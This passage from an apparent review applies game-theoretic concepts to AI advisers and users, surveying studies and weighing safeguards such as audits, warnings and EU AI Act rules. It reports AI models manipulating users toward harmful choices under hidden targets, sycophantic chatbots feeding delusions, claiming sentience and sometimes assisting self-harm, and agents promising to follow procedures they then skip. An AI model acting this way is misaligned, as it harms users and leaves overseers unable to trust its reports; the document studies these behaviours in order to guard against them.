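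Another treatment paired people with each other and let them chat before every round. Participants cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a person than with the AI, although the difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. Earlier experiments, mostly in one-shot games without conversation, had found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people.

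People also seemed to cooperate differently with the AI. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with a human partner, at 40 per cent, but nobody appeared to use it with the AI. Instead, 40 per cent appeared to cooperate with the AI whatever it did, compared with 15 per cent with a human partner. GPT-5.2 seldom defected first, so the data can't cleanly separate people who would always cooperate from people who never had a reason to retaliate. But participants who threatened to punish defection did so only about half the time when it happened. An AI that defected against someone who always cooperates would earn 37 points a round instead of 30, while the person's payoff would fall from 30 to 0.

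Students in Lancaster played the AI with chat and students in Birmingham played it without, so part of the 35-point gap between them could come from the difference in university. Anwar and Georgalos expect little difference between the two groups of students, and 35 points is a lot for a change of university to explain. The experiment also had no pairs of people playing without chat, so it can't show whether chat matters more with an AI than with a person.

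### Do language models play like people?

In the guessing contest, levels 1, 2 and 3 correspond to guesses of 33, 22 and 15. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues in which language models guessed about 18 on average and people 37. By that measure, the models reason two or three steps deep and people about one.

A guess is weak evidence of how a player reasoned, however. The 50s from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 look like level-0 play, but both models' answers included several sentences of reasoning about what the other players might do. Claude 2's answer considered the extreme guesses and chose the middle to balance the risks. GPT-3.5's answer attributed its approach to the "centipede game", which is a different game. A newer model that guesses 18 may be recalling training data about a famous experiment. *Level-k Distinguishable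 Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) partly addresses this problem by using games designed to distinguish the levels.

Fitted levels also depend on the setting. *CHBench* (2025) found that giving models a record of earlier rounds made them look less like level-0 players and more like higher-level ones. When the models could chat, their fitted levels were concentrated at 0 and 2. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the most stable levels, but both models are old, so their stability is weak evidence about current ones.

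Teo argues that language models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for a type of game and don't revise it as play goes on. His evidence includes a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each token put into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a selfish player contributes nothing. People typically start by contributing about half and then give less and less. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, even in a round they knew was the last.

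Teo tested only Qwen 2.5 models, an older open-weight family, with up to 32 billion parameters. His paper cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models in 38 games, where models did switch to defection in the last round of a finite game. The fixed level may therefore be a feature of Qwen 2.5 rather than of language models in general.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a separate review, lists fifteen comparisons of models and people. Most of those that name their models used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Teo proposes that in well-known games, models produce the textbook solution, while people deviate from it systematically. One result he lists counts against this. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is to defect, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time and people 37 per cent. The model was further from the Nash equilibrium than people were, whereas in the guessing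 contest models have usually been closer.

Quantal response estimates are similarly hard to interpret. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits the precision λ to models' choices but deliberately does not compare the results with human estimates. Its λ measures how sharply a model's choices react to a fixed index of how good each action is, and the fit treats every round as independent. A model that consistently follows a simple rule could therefore have a high λ without understanding the game any better than people do.

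Experiments in which people and models face the same opponents allow a more direct comparison. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six models, all now older ones, on rock-paper-scissors: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Like many people, the models often chose their next move by the result of the last round, but they followed such rules more rigidly.

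Against a bot that kept its move after a win and otherwise switched to the throw that would beat its last one, models finished 4.5 wins ahead on average and people 2.0. Against a bot that repeated its move after a loss, people finished 6.4 wins ahead and models 6.4 behind. That bot was easy to beat, since anyone who had just won could win again by repeating their throw. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worst. It finished about 20 wins behind and accounted for more than half of the models' total deficit. Claude 3.7 finished slightly ahead.

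Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with later models in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026). They took existing records of 411 people who each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 bots, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B play under matching conditions. The strongest models won more often than people did, and did so against more complex bots. Newer models have since overtaken these too. The two studies used different bots and payoffs, so the difference in their results can't be attributed entirely to better models. Still, it shows that a solution concept fitted to one generation of models can quickly become unreliable.

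In the Nash equilibrium of this game, a player chooses at random and wins a third of the rounds. But the simpler bots followed a fixed pattern 90 per cent of the time, so a player who worked out the pattern could win nearly every round. To find out how people and models chose their moves, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. They searched for short programs that predicted each player's next move, penalising complexity and checking the programs on data held back from the fitting.

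The programs that best predicted how people and Gemini 2.5 Pro played had the same two parts. One learned which moves had paid off, and the other predicted what the opponent would do next. Gemini's program predicted the opponent in more detail and also took account of what its other moves would have earned, much as a no-regret learner does. A program that predicts behaviour well need not match the process that produced it, and beating a bot is easier than beating a person who adapts. But if the difference carries over to play between people and AI, the AI is more likely to work out the other side's pattern, which is the planner's role in the models of steering a learner.

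## How well do the concepts explain what AI assistants do to users?

In laboratory games the experimenter sets the payoffs, so each concept makes a clear prediction. Trials with conversational assistants are closer to ordinary use, but they reveal less about what users believe and want. They can still test the prediction that users who know how an AI selects its messages, and who respond correctly, will on average do no worse than they would with no advice. If users do worse with advice, they are either wrong about how the AI selects its messages or responding incorrectly to what they know.

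### Manipulation

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. Some participants had to decide on a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, and others had to respond to an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to the agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

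The neutral agent had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden target. It scored 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the good one. A third agent had the same target and a list of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
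| Purchases: switched to the good option | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28% | 12% | 13% |

The abstract gives 36 per cent instead of 28 for harmful switches with the neutral agent, but the reported effect size for purchases, a Cohen's h of 0.68, matches 28. Cohen's h is a standardised difference between two proportions, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The manipulative agent's effect on emotional decisions was also 0.68.

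These results could still fit the concepts in which users have correct beliefs, because the guarantee covers a user's average over all the assistants they might meet, and the researchers chose how many in the trial would be manipulative. Someone used to well-meaning assistants can reasonably trust a bad one. Suppose that in the emotional scenarios each switch to the good option counts as a gain of 1 and each switch to a harmful one as a loss of 1. The average user then gains 0.15 from a neutral assistant and loses 0.31 from a manipulative one, so listening benefits users on average if at least about two in three assistants are neutral. The trial does not show whether users trusted the assistants for this reason or were just gullible.

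Most participants did not notice anything wrong, and between 76 and 87 per cent found the manipulative agents helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13 per cent mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked when they used the plain manipulative agent, and 29 per cent did so with the agent that had tactics. The choices were hypothetical, so people may have taken less care than they would with their own money.

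The list of tactics made little difference to how often people switched. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found something similar with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, investments or food supplements. One version had instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while the other had only the goal. In the policy conversations, such cues appeared in 30 per cent of the first version's responses and 9 per cent of the second's, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs. The first version was more influential on some measures in the other two domains. Counting cues would still have been a poor way to tell which version influenced people more, which is a reason to define manipulation by its effect on choices.

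The comparison group in that study read one-sided information cards, so the study tests what conversation adds to selective information. It does not test whether users would have done better alone. In finance, both versions were better than the cards at reversing people's preferences and at getting them to invest bonus money. In health, the version without instructions to use cues was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already held. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A persuasion model could fit these differences by giving each group its own prior beliefs and thresholds, but it would not have predicted them.

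Other studies find that conversation is persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults changed their political views 41 per cent more (about 3 percentage points) after talking to GPT-4o than after reading a message it had written, and 52 per cent more (about 3.6 points) with GPT-4.5. A conversation lets the AI find out what would convince a particular person, which is how personalisation helps a persuader in theory. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the AI's advantage did not depend on participants being told which it was.

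None of these studies told users how the AI chose its arguments. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) came closer to testing informed users. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or another political question with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against their initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. Some participants first read a warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In the second experiment, some also learned which side the AI would take.

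Without a warning, attitudes moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Warnings cut this movement by 48 per cent, and revealing the AI's side made no significant further difference. If users knew about the selection and updated correctly, the remaining movement would average zero.

Some of the remaining movement may be regression to the mean rather than persuasion. People who happen to give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one next time, and the AI usually argued in that direction. This drift would occur with or without a warning, so the warning may have removed more than half of the actual persuasion. Political attitudes also depend on values, which Bayes's rule does not govern. The experiments suggest that knowing that arguments were selected helps people a lot, but that they still discount those arguments less than a perfect reasoner would.

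Warnings may matter less when the AI can cite facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. When participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief fell by 9.1 points, about 1.8 less than in the standard version. The difference was not statistically clear, but knowing could have reduced the effect by as much as 6.1 points, more than half, so the finding does not contradict the result on politics. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Models of checkable claims predict this pattern, because evidence that users can verify still persuades them even if they distrust the sender.

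### Deference

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how often people follow bad advice. Students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to defend an assigned answer. GPT-4.5 was right on all of the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students adopted its answer to that last question.

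| Student's initial answer to the last question | Feedback after each question? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, right or wrong | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Low confidence, right or wrong | No | 90% | 89% |
| High confidence and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| High confidence and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Under the obedience constraint, a student choosing between two options should accept a recommendation only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a student initially thinks every level of accuracy is equally likely, then after four wrong answers in a row, the chance that the next one is right is 1 in 6, and the student should choose the other option. Yet 61 per cent of the students who had seen four failures and had little confidence in their own answer still followed the AI.

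These students either still trusted AI after the four failures or were convinced by its fifth argument. If it was the argument, they had little reason to believe it, because across that first experiment the AI persuaded 76 per cent of students when it was right on the last question and 82 per cent when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

Students who saw feedback noticed that the AI was unreliable but could not tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9 as explanations. The student's best response depends on which is true. Advice from a careless adviser may deserve no weight, but advice from one that always defends the wrong answer is very useful, because the student can do the opposite.

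Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. Students may still have satisfied the obedience constraint under their own beliefs, since someone who believes that AI is usually right about physics does best to follow it. In this experiment that belief was wrong, and four conversations did little to correct it. Following the AI that gave wrong answers violates the constraint under the AI's true accuracy, so a test of obedience has to specify whose beliefs it uses.

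The results also fit models of learning, in which users adjust to payoffs they can see. When the always-wrong AI disagreed with students who received feedback, they accepted its answer 56 per cent of the time on the first question and 35 per cent on the fourth. Without feedback, there was no clear trend. The AI could also exploit what students had learned. Among students who had seen it give four correct answers, it talked 67 per cent out of a correct answer in which their average confidence was about 95 per cent. An adviser that stays honest only until it can gain by deceiving would use the same plan.

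Persuasion theory is worse at explaining the effect of conversation itself. In the theory, a bare recommendation can achieve whatever a longer message can, provided the user knows the rule behind the message. In the third experiment, where every final recommendation was wrong, a one-line hint changed 17 per cent of answers and a conversation changed 42 per cent. Students evidently responded to explanations that they could not fault, or to the way the AI presented them. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent.

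*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) shows that sycophancy can be hard for users to notice without feedback. Novices worked on a problem-solving task with a chatbot that either endorsed or corrected their misconceptions. Unhelpful over-reliance occurred in 47 per cent of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3 per cent with the one that corrected users. Yet 71 per cent of participants did not notice the sycophancy, and they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. These people resemble the naive user in the formal model of delusional spirals, who assumes a sycophantic chatbot is impartial.

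In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could distort users' picture of reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of even the most common kind, distorted reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

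In some of these conversations, users handed over decisions almost completely. Some repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and accepted complete scripts, including instructions on when to send them. Others called the AI "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. Some users who sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues emphasize that deference is not harmful in itself. A person who writes badly under stress may do better with a script. To apply the obedience constraint, an analyst would need to know what each user would have done alone and how that would have turned out, and a transcript rarely shows either. The users' regret suggests that some recommendations violated the constraint in hindsight, but users who were happy with the outcome had less reason to come back and say so.

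User ratings do not fill this gap. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A user who learns from how a conversation feels can therefore learn to defer more, even if the advice later turns out badly. A provider that trains on such ratings would strengthen the same behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave feedback had changed.

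### False certainty in real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had suffered delusional spirals. Where the model is known, it was mostly GPT-4o. Some users believed they had discovered new physics or awakened a conscious AI. One user died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

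The researchers developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, covering sycophancy, personal attachment, delusions, mental health, and self-harm or violence. A language model then applied the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context.

| What the message does | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
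| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot says that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

Some of these frequencies are probably too high. In a check on 280 randomly drawn messages, ten for each code, the language model found the relevant code in 49, while a majority of the human annotators found it in 25. A few very long logs also dominate the totals, and one person's conversations supply 31 per cent of all messages.

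In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. But the chatbots did not always go along with users. Two researchers checked all the messages that the language model had flagged as expressing suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10 per cent. This mixture fits a chatbot that is sometimes sycophantic better than one that always agrees.

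It is less clear whether these users were naive or unlucky. In the simplest version of the formal model, a user who understands the chatbot becomes 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 per cent of conversations. With hundreds of millions of users, even that rate would affect many people, and a support group for people harmed by chatbots would attract them. Moore and colleagues recruited partly through such a group and excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so their sample cannot show how often spirals occur.

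The users' beliefs about the chatbot are more informative. All 19 wrote as if it were sentient, so they probably did not have an accurate idea of how it chose its words. This supports modelling them as naive rather than informed, although the false belief may have been a result of the spiral rather than its cause.

The sample also has no comparison group of ordinary users, so it cannot show whether sycophancy is more common in conversations that end in delusion. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, but the rate may be similar in conversations that do no harm.

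The evidence for exploitation is weaker still, because exploitation requires a gain for the AI side. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50 per cent longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Longer conversations could benefit a provider that profits from engagement, but providers often say they do not optimise for time spent. Users already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to express affection and to keep talking.

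### Promises about how the AI did its work

People also rely on what an AI tells them about its own actions. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether AI agents followed a procedure they had agreed to, such as opening 50 files one at a time instead of processing them in a batch. It used tool-call logs, which automatically record each operation an agent carries out. Under the default wording, six models, all now older, agreed to the procedure at least 90 per cent of the time overall but followed it in none of 60 sessions.

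Small changes to the prompt or tools had large effects on compliance. When the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied in at least 90 per cent of sessions, but Llama 3.3 complied in only 10 per cent and GPT-4o never complied. Removing the batch tools raised average compliance from 0 to 75 per cent. Compliance also depended on the kind of instruction. It was 97 per cent when models had to record a reason for each decision, but only 4 per cent when they had to mask personal data before analysing it.

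Shin blames training that rewards a model only for what it writes. A model that follows the procedure and one that skips it can then earn the same reward. Shin concludes that a gap between words and actions is "structurally inevitable". But some of the equally rewarded models would keep their promises, so the argument shows only that such training does nothing to prevent the gap.

The paper first compares the models' promises to babbling, then argues that Bayesian persuasion describes them better. On this view, training has shaped the text to make users more confident that the model complied. To test that claim against the alternatives, we need to know how informative a promise is and how users respond to it.

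| Explanation | Does a promise reveal whether the AI complied? | Do users rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative cheap talk | No | No |
| Bayesian persuasion | Partly | Yes, if its known reliability justifies it |
| Credulity | Perhaps not at all | Yes, even if its reliability does not justify it |

The data on the first question count against persuasion. Averaged over the five kinds of task, the models complied 37 per cent of the time. Suppose a user relies on a promise only if the AI is at least 50 per cent likely to keep it. The best rule the AI could commit to would then promise compliance in every session where the AI complies and in 59 per cent of the others, or about 74 per cent of all sessions. Under the default wording, the models agreed more than 90 per cent of the time on every task, which is too often to persuade a user who knows the odds.

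On the second question, nine volunteers read the text from 29 matched pairs of sessions without seeing the logs. The majority correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which the AI had complied. Shin interprets this as successful persuasion, but persuasive text should have made readers believe that the AI had complied, and these readers did not believe it even when it was true. They also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, which looks more like guessing than a shared false belief. Language models that judged the same text were right 40 to 53 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among three categories, so the text was at least somewhat informative.

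The volunteers also differed from ordinary users. They were on guard because their task was to distinguish real compliance from false compliance, and they lost nothing by being wrong. The study did not measure whether people who need the work done would rely on the promise, or whether they would stop if they knew how rarely the AI keeps it. Its data therefore cannot distinguish persuasion from credulity. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students who got no feedback followed an unreliable AI about as often as a reliable one, so many ordinary users would probably believe such a promise.

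## Which safeguards still work when the solution concept changes?

Regulators and providers usually have to choose safeguards before anyone knows which solution concept fits a product. The table shows how much the concept matters in the adviser example. The product and payoffs are the same in every row.

| Model | AI's payoff | User's payoff | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 0 | None |
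| Aligned adviser | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |
| Nash equilibrium with cheap talk | 0 | 0 | Useful information never gets through |
| Nash equilibrium with checkable claims | 0.3 | 0.3 | Silence misleads users who can't tell whether the adviser has evidence |
| Stackelberg equilibrium or Bayesian persuasion | 0.6 | 0 | Manipulation |
| Correlated equilibrium, mediator with no extra facts | 0 | 0 | None with a single user |
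| Bayes correlated equilibrium | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.3 | Manipulation, at the AI's best outcome |
| Quantal response (λ = 5), committed adviser | 0.38 | 0.13 | Manipulation and the user's own errors |
| Quantal response (λ = 5), uncommitted adviser | 0.12 | -0.05 | The user's own errors |
| Level-1 user, level-2 adviser | 1 | -0.4 | Exploitation |
| No-regret user, adviser that plans ahead | About 0.6 | About 0 | Manipulation, including honesty that stops once it has won trust |

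Sales figures alone rarely show which row applies. An adviser that sells 30 per cent of products may be recommending only the good ones, or it may be using the persuasion rule on hesitant users who follow half of its recommendations, in which case the users gain nothing.

### Six safeguards

The next table gives the user's payoff under each safeguard in three cases. The rational user has correct beliefs and best responds, while the credulous user believes whatever the adviser says.

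| Safeguard | Uncommitted adviser, rational user | Committed adviser, rational user | Uncommitted adviser, credulous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | -0.4 |
| Publish binding rules that the adviser writes | 0 | 0 | -0.4 |
| Allow only factual claims about quality | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Warn users that the adviser wants sales | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a rival, with commission only for the adviser the user picks | 0 | 0.3 | -0.4 |
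| Audit a published rule that 75 per cent of recommended products must be good | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Limit how fast the adviser adapts | 0 | 0 | -0.4 |

Publishing binding rules doesn't help the user here, but it raises the adviser's payoff from 0 to 0.6, because users can believe an adviser they would otherwise ignore. In the quick-or-careful game, the user's payoff halves when the provider publishes a rule to give quick and careful answers equally often. Publication helps when a provider already behaves well and users don't know it.

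A ban on false claims works against an uncommitted adviser, because the user can infer from silence that the product is bad. A committed adviser can defeat the ban's purpose without lying. It warns the user about four in seven of the bad products and says nothing about any other product. A product without a warning is good with probability one half, so the user buys it, and the adviser's payoff is again 0.6 and the user's is 0.

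The credulous user in the table is safe only because a single fact settles the question. If every bad laptop has an excellent screen, the adviser can recommend every bad laptop by praising its screen. The ban on inventing facts can backfire with users who know about sycophancy, because selective reporting is harder to detect than invention.

Warnings help users who are wrong about the adviser, but users can overreact to them. Suppose credulous users respond to a warning by ignoring every adviser. They avoid a loss of 0.4 with an adviser that recommends everything, but give up a gain of 0.3 with an honest one. The warning helps them on average only if fewer than four in seven advisers are honest.

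Some people also recognise flattery without resisting it. Chandra and colleagues describe two men in widely reported cases of delusional spirals who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. In studies they cite, some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others accepted or welcomed it.

Competition protects users who can compare the advisers' rules, provided that only the adviser they pick earns the commission. It doesn't help if both advisers earn from any sale, and it can leave users worse off if they pick whichever adviser flatters them most. Collina and colleagues describe work by Gradwohl and colleagues in which competition can force senders to reveal everything if each of them might be perfectly aligned with the user and none is sure what the others want. Users can also commit to using only the provider that does best in their tests, as Collina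 and colleagues suggest.

The audit in the table works in all three cases because it sets a standard for results. The adviser can recommend all the good products and one in seven of the bad ones, so even a user who believes everything gets 0.2. If the adviser wrote the rules itself, it could choose the persuasion rule and pass. The audit would then make that rule credible and bring the adviser sales it could not otherwise make. Even a good standard needs an auditor who can find out which products were good and who keeps sampling ordinary conversations after the adviser has built a good record.

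Limits on adaptation matter only when interactions are repeated or personalized. They can preserve the benefit ordinary users get when an adviser must use one rule for everyone. But slowing a system's adaptation can also make it a leader, which can leave users worse off, as in the quick-or-careful game.

A speed limit may not prevent steering either. Zhang and colleagues describe a planner that first explores how a learner responds and then settles on a policy. The exploration needs to take up only a vanishing share of a long relationship, so a system that explores at half the speed may still have plenty of time. The planner also needs only a good estimate of how the learner would respond to each policy, not the learner's exact payoffs. A limit on what the provider may record about each user therefore looks more promising than a limit on speed.

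### What the rules assume about users

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system by the start of the interaction. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, exempts cases where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice lets people make informed decisions and calibrate their trust.

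The notice would not change the result for any user who already knows that the adviser is an AI. To judge how far to trust it, users also need to know what the adviser gains from a sale or how it chooses its recommendations, and the duty requires disclosing neither. Users must instead work out how much to trust the adviser from the word "AI". They may get this wrong, since students in one experiment overestimated how well language models reason, and people in another followed AI advisers more often than human ones.

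The Act also bans some forms of manipulation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, explains. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the main conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
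- The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The provider need not intend the effect, and the ban can cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

A committed adviser would probably fall outside this ban, because its users know its rule and on average lose nothing by listening. An adviser that lies to credulous users is easier to call deceptive, but a bad laptop may not count as significant harm. Under Recital 29 of the Act, common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban therefore covers something close to exploitation and does not entitle users to the 0.3 they would get from an aligned adviser.

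Some of the Commission's guidance also relies on warnings. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that a provider does not break the ban when its system misleads people through hallucination, as long as the provider has warned them that this can happen. The Forum adds that the legal idea of an average consumer may be little help when an AI personalises its messages. An adviser with a separate rule for each person could leave each of them barely willing to buy, without ever sending the message that would persuade an average consumer.

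Providers' own specifications can be stricter than the law. Anthropic's Constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to deceive or manipulate users, even when the harm would not be significant. But users can't tell from these documents whether the model follows them, or what instructions another business has added. Until outsiders can test the product in ordinary use, a published specification is closer to cheap talk than to a visible commitment.

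### Planning without knowing the AI's aims

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how much to rely on an AI that may be helpful or hostile. Suppose a hospital has the same payoffs as the user in the adviser example: +1 for treating a patient who needs it, -1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. The hospital chooses which patient traits the AI may use, and the AI reports how those traits relate to the need for treatment. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a hostile one can lie as long as its report fits what the hospital already knows, including the overall share of patients who need treatment.

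If 30 per cent of patients need treatment, the hospital gets 0 by ignoring the AI. If the hospital trusts the AI fully, it lets the AI use a trait that 30 per cent of patients have. The hospital then gets 0.3 at best, when the patients with the trait are exactly those who need treatment, and -0.3 at worst, when none of them need it.

The hospital can limit the risk by choosing a rarer trait. If only 10 per cent of patients have it, the hospital can gain or lose at most 0.1. The AI can't get the hospital to treat the other 90 per cent, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be 45 per cent of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 30 per cent need treatment.

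Here the possible gain always equals the possible loss. A hospital that maximises its expected payoff and considers only these two extremes should therefore trust the AI fully if the AI is more likely to be aligned than hostile, and ignore it otherwise. The rarer traits are useful to a hospital that sets a fixed limit on the harm it will accept.

The risks grow as the share of patients who need treatment approaches one half. If 40 per cent need it, a hostile AI can claim that the need lies among the 60 per cent without the trait. Trusting the AI fully then risks losing 0.6 to gain 0.4, which is worthwhile only if the chance of hostility is below one third. If that chance is between one third and one half, the hospital does best with a trait that just under 20 per cent of patients have, which risks about 0.2 to gain about 0.2.

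A shopper can apply the same idea by setting a quota. Buying at most 30 per cent of the products considered limits the loss to 0.3, even if the adviser deliberately picks bad ones. Without a quota, a credulous shopper loses 0.4 to an adviser that only wants sales. Setting the quota requires a reliable estimate of how many products are good, and planning for a hostile adviser may be too cautious when the real one only wants its commission.

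How much to delegate can also depend on the kind of decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that people can rationally delegate particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI if it is accurate or capable enough, but that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment.

### Planning for users who make mistakes

A leader may also be unsure how the follower will respond. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, let the follower choose any action whose payoff is within δ of the best. The leader then picks the strategy x that maximises

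min u_L(x, j) over all j with u_F(x, j) > max_k u_F(x, k) - δ,

where u_L and u_F are the leader's and the follower's payoffs, and j and k are follower actions. This allows for noise, misperception and wrong estimates of what the follower wants, without modelling any of them.

In the quick-or-careful game, a user who makes even a tiny mistake may check instead of relying if the provider mixes quick and careful answers evenly. This cuts the provider's payoff from 3.5 to 1.5. If δ is 0.2, the robust strategy is to give careful answers 60 per cent of the time. The user then relies, because checking would give them 0.2 less. The provider gets 3.4, and the user gets 0.6 instead of 0.5.

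Gan and colleagues prove that robustness lowers the leader's payoff by at most δ/Δ when payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is below Δ. Δ is the largest margin by which the leader can make any chosen follower action better than all the others. They prove this by mixing the ordinary Stackelberg strategy with the strategy that most strongly favours the intended response, which gets weight δ/Δ. Every other response is then worse for the follower than the intended one by at least δ.

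Simpler strategies can do much worse than the robust one. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the ordinary Stackelberg strategy and the strategy designed for any follower action both fall at least 0.25 short of it. But computing a robust strategy, even approximately, is NP-hard in general, although it is manageable when the follower has few actions.

The guarantee protects whoever leads, so it suits an auditor who commits to an inspection plan without knowing exactly how providers will respond. When the provider leads, users may benefit, as they do in the quick-or-careful game, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that benefit.

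### A procedure for choosing a concept

An analyst can choose a concept by testing how the product and its users behave.

| Question | Observable test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy fixed? | Repeat the same requests over several weeks, from new and old accounts | The AI side may be a leader | Compare how fast each side adapts; the faster one tends to follow |
| Can users see the policy? | Ask users to predict how often the AI favours its provider, and compare their answers with the logs | Stackelberg equilibrium or Bayesian persuasion, if the policy is also fixed | Cheap talk, even if the provider has published rules |
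| Can users check the claims? | Give users a sample of claims and measure how many they verify, and at what cost | A model of disclosure | Keep the model chosen so far |
| Do users share signals? | Compare the answers given to people who affect each other with what independent answers would look like | Correlated or Bayes correlated equilibrium | Analyse each user separately |
| Do users allow for the AI's incentives? | Tell a random half of users about the incentives and see whether their choices change | Best response, perhaps with noise | Level-k, cursed or naive users |
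| Is contact repeated, with results that users see? | See whether a bad result changes the user's next choice | A model of learning | A one-off game |

If users change their behaviour in the test of incentives, this suggests that they had not allowed for those incentives. If their behaviour stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because they may have known about the incentives already or may not know how to use the information. Users' predictions about the AI help to distinguish these cases.

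If the tests leave more than one concept plausible, the analyst can work out each safeguard's effect under each plausible concept and prefer the safeguard whose worst result is highest. In the table of safeguards, that is the audit, which gives the user at least 0.2 under every concept.

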